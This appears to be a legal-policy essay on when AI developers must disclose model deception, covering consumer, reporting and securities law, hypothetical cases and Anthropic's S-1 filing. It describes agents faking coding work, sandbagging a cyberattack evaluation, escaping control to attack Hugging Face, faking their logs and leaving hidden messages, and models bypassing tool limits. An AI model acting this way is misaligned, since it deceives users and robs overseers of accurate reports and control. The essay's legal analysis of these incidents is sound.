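| The current agent stays, and the programmer doesn't check its work | 180 |
| The developer restores the previous agent, and the programmer doesn't check its work | 118 |
| The current agent stays, and the programmer checks every task | 93 |

With these invented figures, a rollback would save an unsuspecting programmer 62 hours, while a warning would save 87 if the programmer followed it. The warning is better for customers as a whole only if more than about 71% of them follow it. Fewer may do so, since the FTC cites a finding that users accept most AI outputs unchecked. The developer could avoid the choice by offering both agents and publishing both rates, or by building the check into the product.

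The recall laws would require none of this for most of case B's customers, because they are in no physical danger. But one customer is a hospital that uses the agent to test its dose software. If a recall law covered the agent, and the developer knew that hospitals used it this way, the developer would have to report the finding even if no patient had yet received a wrong dose. It would also have to report before it had a repair, as Waymo had to for its closed-lane defect.

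## Reporting laws written for AI developers

Recall laws cover few AI models, but California has had a reporting law for the largest ones since January 2026. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires the developers of these models to publish some safety information and to report the worst incidents to the state, even if nobody has complained or sued. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three laws are about catastrophes, so a model could regularly lie to its users without triggering them.

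### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model whose training uses more than 10^26 computing operations. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts later fine-tuning toward that total. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year are classed as "large" and have extra duties.

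Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. A smaller developer's report needs only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. The law doesn't require any particular tests, so a company that never tested for deception has no result to summarize.

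A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also provide expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. Case B's faked coding work falls far short of this definition. Even if it cost customers $1 billion in wasted time, the loss would come from millions of separate tasks and would not be property damage.

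Models that a company uses only internally need no transparency report. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page has instructions for submitting these summaries confidentially. An earlier version of the bill would have required such assessments to be public. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal of this requirement among several concessions to the bill's opponents. Another concession reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

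The public can therefore learn of findings about unreleased models only if the developer chooses to publish them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that its upcoming model Astra had reached a threshold at which it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and that the company had paused some internal work on the model. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to announce that finding publicly before Astra's release.

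The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which protects the developer in case C when it first publishes its safety rating. The exemption would not cover repeating the rating after the developer discovers that the model sandbagged the test. It is less clear whether a developer "makes" a statement by leaving an old page online. Unlike a private consumer claim, this rule doesn't depend on a sale, so it also applies to statements about how a company contains models that nobody can buy.

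Only the state attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty applies only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers face no fine under SB 53 if they fail to report incidents, though they are also required to.

### When a model deceives its developer

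A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. They are theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth kind covers deception, and it applies before anyone gets hurt if four conditions are met:

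1. The model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer".
2. It does so to subvert the developer's "controls or monitoring".
3. This happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".
4. The way it happens "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Case A fails the third condition. The developer built the test to see whether the model would lie, so all 12 lies fall within the exclusion. Case A would still fail if the model had lied in 600 of the 1,000 runs, or if the lies had been far more dangerous, because the exclusion depends on the test's purpose, not its results.

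Case B fails the first condition because the agent deceives customers rather than the developer. An agent that fakes a test report for the developer's own programmers does deceive the developer, but a faked report rarely disables monitoring or threatens 50 lives.

Case C may be reportable. The model underperformed on an evaluation designed to measure skill at cyberattacks, not to bring out sandbagging, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. The evaluation is arguably a control if its result determines which safeguards the model gets. The fourth condition then depends on what the model was hiding. An ability to attack power grids could satisfy it, but skill at guessing weak passwords would not. A developer that knows only that the score is unreliable would have to test the model again to find out whether it has anything to report.

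The attack on Hugging Face shows that nearly every condition of case D is arguable. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied the definition to the attack soon after OpenAI disclosed it. They thought the exclusion probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill on a set task and apparently never considered an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, because the agents might have used every available means without hiding anything. They thought the fourth condition was the hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

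California officials also concluded that OpenAI did not have to report. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson added that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

Later that month, the evaluation group METR, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate, found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs is a fairly literal way to deceive a developer's monitoring, so the case that the first two conditions are met now looks much stronger. The fourth is still open to dispute, because breaking into a site that hosts AI models doesn't show that agents could kill dozens of people. But the condition requires only increased risk. About 700 agents escaped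 their developer's control and joined an attack on a real company with no human directing them, and two of the law's three routes to catastrophe describe conduct of that kind.

For the developer in case D, the duty to report may therefore depend on whether its agent hid what it did. SB 53 probably requires no report if the agent got out through an unsecured route and wrecked a stranger's database without concealing it. If the agent also altered its logs, the developer has a much harder decision.

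Arnold and Llerena object that this makes a company decide that its model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk has increased before it must report, although the state wants reports partly to help answer such questions. They would require reports of unexpected events, signs of advanced dangerous abilities, and safety failures, as well as model theft and loss of control even when they cause no harm. Because California requires little more than the date, a short description and the reasons why the incident qualifies, a broader trigger would add little work for developers. The office receiving the reports would have to sort through many minor events, but that seems worthwhile to learn of the next escape before it injures someone.

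### New York, Connecticut and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Arnold and Llerena point out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, so case D will be uncertain in all three states. New York requires reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days, so the state will learn of the same few incidents sooner. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

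Connecticut's SB 5 requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of anonymized internal reports of catastrophic risk (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026, *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*). This requirement does not inform the public, but it will make it harder for directors to claim later that they were not told about the risks.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. It presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets the reporting deadlines.

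| Law | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | Public or confidential | Penalty or legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Confidential, with anonymized yearly totals | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same definition as California's | A new state technology office | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Confidential | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
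| Connecticut SB 5 | Internal reports of catastrophic risk | The company's officers and directors | Every quarter | Internal | Evidence of what directors knew, in later lawsuits |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incident, such as a death, serious property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Mostly confidential | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

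The European rules fit cases C and D better than the American ones do. Developers that sign the Code must guard against sandbagging when they test a model. They must also send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and update it if they have reason to believe their assessment was materially wrong, for instance if they discover that the model deliberately failed a test of dangerous skills. This is the nearest any of these laws comes to an express duty to disclose sandbagging, although the disclosure goes to a regulator.

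For case D, the Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, whether or not the model deceived anyone. But nobody has released the model in this case. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) consider it less clear that EU law covers internal use, because the Act does not expressly mention it. The Code defines "use" to include use by the developer itself, but it binds only the companies that signed it.

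Illinois's SB 315 also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to review whether they have complied (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor who reads incident logs might notice an event that the company had decided not to report. California mostly depends on the company's own judgment or on an employee who comes forward. Its SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing safety staff who take serious concerns to the attorney general.

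### Complaints and enforcement so far

The known complaints under SB 53 allege that a developer broke its own safety commitments, not that it failed to report an incident. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this, saying the framework's wording was ambiguous (Nolan, 2026). In September the same group said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

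If OpenAI did break its framework, it violated a legal duty, because SB 53 made these formerly voluntary promises binding. But a developer can avoid future violations by promising less. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, warns that many leading developers are quietly retreating from their safety commitments, KQED reports. SB 53 makes this harder to do quietly, because a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

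Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Outsiders cannot easily find out, because they cannot tell how many reports the state office has received, if any. That should change slightly in 2027, when the office must begin publishing anonymized yearly information about the incidents it has reviewed.

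California had apparently announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December. Attorney General Bonta's office has used its general powers more visibly than SB 53. He announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued under nuisance and unfair competition law.

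The attack also changed some minds about the law. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The plans revive parts of a stricter bill he vetoed in 2024. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, still lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents among California's unfinished tasks.

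New York is preparing to enforce its own law, the RAISE Act. The state opened a registration website for large developers on November 10, and its attorney general announced an AI unit a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Federal law and the state statutes

Federal law had not displaced these statutes by early December 2026, but the federal government has tried to override them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI out of concern that too many rules will slow development. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state law, so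 the task force would have to persuade a judge that the Constitution or a federal statute overrides it.

SB 53 allows a federal rule to replace its reporting duty. The law does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least roughly as strict as the state's.

Congress was considering three major proposals on December 4, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

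The three are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

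The SAFE AI Act would help most in cases C and D. An evaluator working inside the developer could read the logs without waiting for the developer to decide whether an event meets a legal definition, and the company whose systems the agent damaged would have a clearer claim for its losses. Voluntary access has been more limited. The research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. Charnock and colleagues report that the groups could not query the model involved, and Mission Local reports that the groups agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

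### What compliance leaves untouched

A developer that meets all its SB 53 obligations may still owe its customers a disclosure. The law states that its duties add to those under other laws. The two sets of duties also have different audiences. A programmer, for example, would not learn about an agent's faked work from a confidential report to an emergency office.

The developer in case A might argue that the legislature deliberately excluded provoked findings from SB 53, so consumer law should not require it to disclose them. California's highest court made this kind of argument difficult in *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), holding that another law protects a business from an unfair competition claim only if that law bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. SB 53 leaves provoked findings out of a reporting duty, but that doesn't permit a company to hide them.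 SB 53 therefore doesn't weaken the consumer claim in case A, which is already weak for the reasons given earlier.

Compliance is also only a partial defense when someone gets hurt. Under the Third Restatement, a jury may consider that a product met a safety statute but can still find it defective. SB 53 sets no safety standard for models, so a developer's compliance with it would be weak evidence that its warning was adequate.

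A customer who lost money because an AI developer violated SB 53 by making a false statement about catastrophic risk could try suing under California's Unfair Competition Law. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), California's highest court let bank customers use that law to sue over breaches of a federal disclosure statute, even though Congress had removed their right to sue under the statute itself. The developer would argue that SB 53 lets only the attorney general sue for penalties, and the customer would reply that a refund is not a penalty.

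The required documents may matter more than the penalties. Pao and colleagues warn that regulators and plaintiffs can compare each new transparency report with a company's marketing. For example, if a developer's system card describes monitoring for one family of models but its website promises monitoring for "all" of them, a lawyer can find the contradiction without a leak.

### The First Amendment and forced disclosure

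The First Amendment limits a government's power to make companies speak. The usual test for commercial disclosures comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the US Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no legal fees" for clients who lost to disclose that those clients might still owe court costs. Under this test, a government may require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and does not unduly burden the business. Courts are much stricter with laws that compel opinions or speech on contested issues, and usually strike them down.

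xAI has tested these limits. A California law called AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued, arguing that the law compelled its speech and would expose its trade secrets. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued. The judge reasoned that consumers could use the information to assess a model's quality and reliability, according to Pao and colleagues. The ruling did not decide the merits, and xAI was appealing it in June.

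That reasoning would support a law requiring the developer in case B to publish its 4% figure, which helps a buyer judge reliability more than a list of data sources does. It gives less support to SB 53's incident reports, because consumers don't see them. California would have to defend the reports as a way to protect public safety.

Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 show where a challenge to SB 53 might succeed. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and extremism, because it probably compelled them to take positions on controversial questions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court found that a law requiring online businesses to assess how their services might harm children probably violated the First Amendment by making them give opinions about harm. Those assessments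 were confidential, so keeping a report from the public doesn't remove the constitutional problem.

SB 53 is less open to challenge than either law. It requires a large developer to summarize the risk assessments it has done under its own framework, but doesn't dictate their conclusions. The incident report is more vulnerable in one respect, because the developer must explain why an incident qualifies. That means telling the state that the model deceived the developer and increased the risk of catastrophe, which the developer may sincerely dispute.

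The wording of a required disclosure can decide such a case. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit rejected a California cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because most regulators disagreed that it caused cancer, which made the warning controversial. A law that forced the developer in case A to announce "This model is deceptive" could fail for a similar reason, since experts disagree about what staged tests prove. A law that required the developer to say "In a test designed to provoke lying, this model lied in 12 of 1,000 runs" would be much easier to defend.

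## What investors must be told

California keeps developers' incident reports confidential, but a company must publish a registration statement before it can sell shares to the public. Securities law can therefore make a finding public when consumer law doesn't. Under securities law, a finding's importance also depends on its effect on the whole company. A fault too rare to change any one customer's decision can matter to shareholders if the developer could lose its largest contracts because of it, and shareholders can also lose money because of a model that nobody has bought.

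Only investors can enforce these rules privately. In *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), the US Supreme Court limited private suits under the main antifraud rule to people who bought or sold the security. A programmer who has done neither can read a developer's filing, but has no claim under securities law if it omits the faked work in case B.

### What matters to an investor

In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court called a fact material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended this test to decisions about buying and selling shares. The company, Basic, had falsely denied three times that it was discussing a merger. Because merger talks can fail, the Court said their materiality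 depended on both how likely the merger was and how much it would matter to the company.

The Court took this approach from a case about an internal finding, *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968). In November 1963, a mining company drilled an exploratory hole in Ontario and found a core remarkably rich in copper and zinc. One hole could not establish the size of the deposit, but a federal appeals court held that the result was material, partly because employees who knew of it had rushed to buy shares. The company was allowed to keep the result secret while it acquired the surrounding land, but its employees broke the law by trading on it. Staff at a listed AI developer are likewise barred from trading on a material unpublished finding.

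A company also cannot dismiss a finding just because it rests on a small number of cases. Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy that allegedly brought in about 70% of its sales. Doctors and researchers had told the company about more than 10 patients who lost their sense of smell after using Zicam, and some users had sued. Matrixx publicly called reports linking Zicam to loss of smell completely unfounded. When shareholders sued, it argued that the reports were immaterial because they did not show a statistically significant increase in risk. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument because doctors and regulators often act on evidence that is not statistically significant.

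The Court required attention to the source, content and context of the reports, and said that their mere existence would usually not be enough to make them material. Case B has some of that context because the hard tasks resemble work that customers pay for. Four fakes in 100 tasks could therefore be material, even though the confidence interval is wide. Case A has three times as many incidents but much less context, since the developer has never seen the model lie in ordinary use.

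### A 2% chance of losing 30% of revenue

Suppose a developer has revenue of $10 billion a year, including $3 billion from its coding agent, and a test finding creates a 2% chance that it will have to withdraw the agent. The expected loss is 0.02 × $3 billion, or $60 million, which is 0.6% of revenue. That is below the 5% that accountants often use as a rule of thumb for errors in financial statements. But SEC staff warned in 1999 that companies may not rely on a percentage alone, and the expected loss leaves out most of what an investor would want to know, including that withdrawing the agent would eliminate 30% of revenue.

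For one thing, revenue is not profit. Suppose the developer spends $8 billion a year and makes a $2 billion profit. If withdrawing the agent saved only $1 billion in costs, because the developer had committed to paying for years of computing power, the withdrawal would eliminate the whole profit, even though the expected loss of $40 million is only 2% of it.

Real developers have this kind of exposure. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that some of Anthropic's agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion.

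The 2% chance of withdrawal is also an estimate. If the true chance could be anywhere from 0.5% to 8%, the expected loss of revenue ranges from $15 million to $240 million. The finding adds little to the total mix of information if investors already assume a 2% chance of withdrawal, but it may change their view of both the product and the management if the developer has advertised its agent as honest. A new finding is therefore less likely to change investors' views when the developer regularly publishes its failure rates.

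A court would have trouble ruling this finding immaterial as a matter of law, and a jury could reasonably decide either way. The company would find the 2% figure hard to explain in court if it had ignored an employee's memo reporting it.

### When a company may stay silent

A company does not have to disclose a fact just because it is material. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibit fraud in connection with buying or selling securities. Part (b) of the rule covers false statements and half-truths.

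In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), shareholders sued a company for not discussing a coming international limit on sulfur in shipping fuel, even though one of its businesses stored high-sulfur oil. They argued that SEC rules required the company to disclose this known uncertainty. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a pure omission does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), even if another rule required disclosure. Shareholders suing under Rule 10b-5(b) must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The SEC can still enforce its own disclosure requirements.

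Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is broader but applies only to registration statements. It makes a company liable for leaving out a material fact that SEC rules require it to include.

| | Rule 10b-5(b) | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Statements connected with trading in a security | Registration statements |
| Is a pure omission enough? | No | Yes, if SEC rules required the fact |
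| What must investors prove about the company's state of mind? | Intent or, in most courts, recklessness | Nothing |
| Who can sue? | Buyers or sellers who relied on the misleading statement, or on a market price that reflected it | Buyers who can trace their shares to that registration statement |

No SEC rule specifically requires a company to report deception by its models, but two general rules could cover such a finding. Item 105 of Regulation S-K requires companies to disclose risk factors, which are warnings about what could harm their business. Item 303 requires them to discuss known uncertainties reasonably likely to have a material effect on results. Both rules may apply if the staff in case B expect large customers to leave after learning of the faked work.

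Section 11 also gives directors and underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, a reason to look for findings, because they can defend themselves by proving that they investigated reasonably. Rijo reports that Anthropic's filing named 22 underwriters. A bank's lawyers have good reason to request the logs behind a safety claim, and few customers could obtain those logs.

After the offering, an American company has no general duty to announce every material finding at once. It files quarterly and annual reports, and must report certain events sooner. For example, under a rule the SEC adopted in 2023, it must report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. But that rule concerns threats to the company's own systems and information, and in case D the developer's agent damaged somebody else's.

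The European Union and Britain require more from companies that chose to have their shares traded there. These companies must publish inside information as soon as possible if it directly concerns them and would be likely to affect their share price significantly. They may delay to protect a legitimate interest if the delay doesn't mislead the public and the information stays confidential. A serious finding would trigger this duty even if the company had never mentioned the subject.

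### Warnings about things that have already happened

A warning about a risk can itself mislead investors. In March 2018 Google discovered that a software bug had exposed private data from its social network, Google+. An internal memo warned that disclosing the bug would attract regulators. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then filed two quarterly reports stating that its risk factors, which included a warning that privacy problems could damage its business, had not materially changed. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let shareholders pursue the claim that the reports were misleading, because the company had described a risk as hypothetical when it had already come about. The claim could proceed even though Google had fixed the bug.

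The court went further in *In re Facebook* (2023). Facebook had warned that improper use of its users' data could harm its business, although it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. Facebook argued that the misuse had not yet harmed its business when it gave the warning. The majority held that the warning could still mislead, because it presented the misuse itself as only a possibility.

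Other appeals courts are more lenient. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), some of KFC's chicken in China had failed tests for drug residues. The Sixth Circuit treated risk warnings as statements about the future, which investors would not read as a report on current problems. The Third Circuit's *Williams v. Globus Medical* (2017) takes a middle position. After dropping a distributor, a medical device company had warned that losing distributors could reduce its sales. The court found no duty to update the warning because the shareholders had not shown that sales were already suffering.

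The Supreme Court heard argument on the Facebook decision but dismissed the case in November 2024 without deciding it, so the courts remain divided. If the developer in case D warns that its models "could" escape and damage its reputation, the Ninth Circuit would probably consider the warning misleading because a model has already escaped. The Third Circuit would focus more on whether the developer's reputation had suffered. The Sixth Circuit might find no problem with the warning. The leading developers have their headquarters in California, where the Ninth Circuit's rule applies in federal court.

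### The four cases as investments

Case A is the least likely to be material, unless the developer has told investors that its models do not lie to their operators. Whether Case B is material depends on how much revenue the agent brings in and on its rivals' failure rates. A 4% rate is more worrying to shareholders if customers can easily switch to an agent that cheats in fewer than 1% of tasks.

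In Case C, suppose the developer repeats the published safety rating as a fact in its registration statement before anyone discovers the sandbagging. The developer has acted honestly, so it has not committed fraud. But section 11 makes a company liable even for innocent misstatements, so the developer could owe investors money if the rating was material. Presenting the rating as an opinion would reduce this risk. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court gave honest opinions in registration statements much the same protection that opinions given to buyers receive, with similar limits.

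Case D was difficult for consumer law because nobody had bought the model, but that does not matter for disclosure to investors. An escape can lead to lawsuits, new regulation and a pause in testing, all of which cost money. Whether the escape is material will depend largely on the size of those costs.

### What Anthropic told investors

Section 11 applies to a registration statement as it stood when it took effect, so a company can correct an earlier draft by amending it before then. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC. Its models' break-ins became public on July 30, almost three months before investors saw Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. That filing carried the standard notice that the SEC had not judged its accuracy or adequacy. The company filed its first amendment on November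 2 and its third, Anthropic's *S-1/A-3*, on November 17, two days before the shares began trading.

In its SEC filing, Anthropic described some of its models' misbehavior as events that had already happened. Mills reports that the company disclosed that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail, and that four of its models had accessed real companies' systems without authorization. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Other passages, quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) and ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), describe what could happen.

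| Subject | What Anthropic wrote | Past event or possibility? |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Its models now get around some safety techniques more successfully, in part by hiding their aims or what they do | Past event |
| Measuring alignment | Its ability to do so "may decline as a result" | Possibility |
| Misaligned behavior in internal use | It "could undermine" the company's work, including safety research, or put models outside intended controls | Possibility |
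| Safeguards against misuse and misbehavior | They "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" | Both |
| Harmful action at scale without human intervention | "There is a risk" of it | Possibility |

The first row is the most important for investors who want to know whether deception is a present problem, and Anthropic stated it plainly. The second is harder to judge. In its August risk report, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer captured gains in capability, Axios reported. That concerns the model's abilities rather than its inclinations. But Anthropic had also admitted that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the hacking incidents revealed. A shareholder's lawyer could argue that Anthropic's audits had already started to become less reliable. Anthropic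 could answer that missing something doesn't mean its audits have become less reliable.

The passage on internal use is the weakest of the conditional passages. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) came out on October 9, 17 days before the filing. It describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around a web retrieval tool's limits. Some of the affected sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic reported minimal real-world impact and considered these events much less severe than the July incidents.

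A model that gets around the limits of its own tool has arguably operated outside its intended controls, at least in a small way. In the Ninth Circuit, "has resulted, and could again result", which Anthropic used for its safeguards, would have been safer than "could". A claim based on this passage would still be hard to win. A court would consider the whole filing, including the incidents it describes as fact, and Anthropic had already published the October examples. Shareholders would also have to show that events with so little impact were material to a company of Anthropic's size.

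The filing's reassurances deserve as much attention as its warnings. According to Mills, Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models behind the break-ins pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, attributed the July incidents and AISI's incident to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Both accounts can be true, because a model can do harm while pursuing the task it was given. But an investor who knew only the first account might think the models had behaved better than they did.

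Anthropic made a more significant addition in the November 2 amendment, writing that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", Rijo reports. This is a forecast about capability, not a finding of deception, but it could trigger extra safety rules. Companies usually get some statutory protection for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but Congress excluded initial public offerings. Anthropic therefore had more reason to choose its words carefully than a company that was already public.

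### Whether 93 pages inform anyone

Anthropic's 335-page filing has 93 pages of risk factors, about 28% of the total (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risk factors, at most 15%, even though it also had to cover rockets and satellites.

An investor who took more pages of warnings to mean worse model behavior would have ranked the two developers in the wrong order. In Gray Swan's later tests, Grok 4.7 cheated about 12 times as often as Claude Fable 5.2. SpaceX could not have disclosed those results because they did not yet exist, and a short warning can be more specific than a long one.

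Mills puts Anthropic's risk factors at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's stock offering. At 250 words a minute, they would take more than four and a half hours to read. SEC rules discourage generic warnings and require a summary of no more than two pages if the risk factors run longer than 15 pages. Companies still have a strong incentive to include everything, because a court is more likely to punish them for omitting a risk than for making the section tedious.

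Mills calls Anthropic's filing unusually candid. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger cited earlier as thezvi, disagrees. He thinks Anthropic played down the danger considerably, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary business matters. He describes such filings as mostly repetitive boilerplate that nobody will read, but says the important parts still matter.

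Research on annual reports supports both halves of that remark. *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (Loughran and McDonald, 2017) found that investors downloaded the average company's annual report from the SEC's website only about 28 times in the first two days. Yet *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) found that companies that changed the wording of their reports tended to have lower returns in the following months, and that changes to risk factors were especially informative. Few people seem to notice such changes at first, but anyone who compares the versions can find them. A reader who compared Anthropic's October and November filings would have found the sentence about accelerated progress.

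Most of the misbehavior in the filing was already public. Anthropic had described the break-ins in its own reports weeks or months earlier. The filing therefore added less to public knowledge than its length suggests, but it made the company answerable to investors under section 11 for the accuracy of its account, which a blog post would not have done.

### Shareholder suits so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public shareholder suit over a model's deceptive or misaligned behavior. The closest recent case is about training data. According to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, a shareholder alleges that Alphabet's directors ignored signs that the company was misleading the public and unlawfully training its models on creative works, images and voiceprints. The shareholder is suing on Alphabet's behalf, in what is called a derivative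 suit, so any money recovered would normally go to the company.

An older case, *In re Upstart Holdings* (2023), concerned a model's behavior more directly. A federal judge in Ohio let shareholders pursue some claims that an online lender had overstated how well its AI model adapted to changes in the economy. A developer that exaggerated its agent's honesty could face a similar suit.

Anthropic's investors have had little reason to sue. The Associated Press reported an offering price of $83 a share, and Fortune reported on December 4 that the shares were about 45% above that. Under section 11, an investor's loss is measured from no more than the offering price, so an investor who still holds shares worth $120 has no loss to recover. If an investor bought at $83 and the shares were worth $60 when the suit began, damages would start at $23 a share, and Anthropic could reduce them by proving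 that something else had caused the fall.

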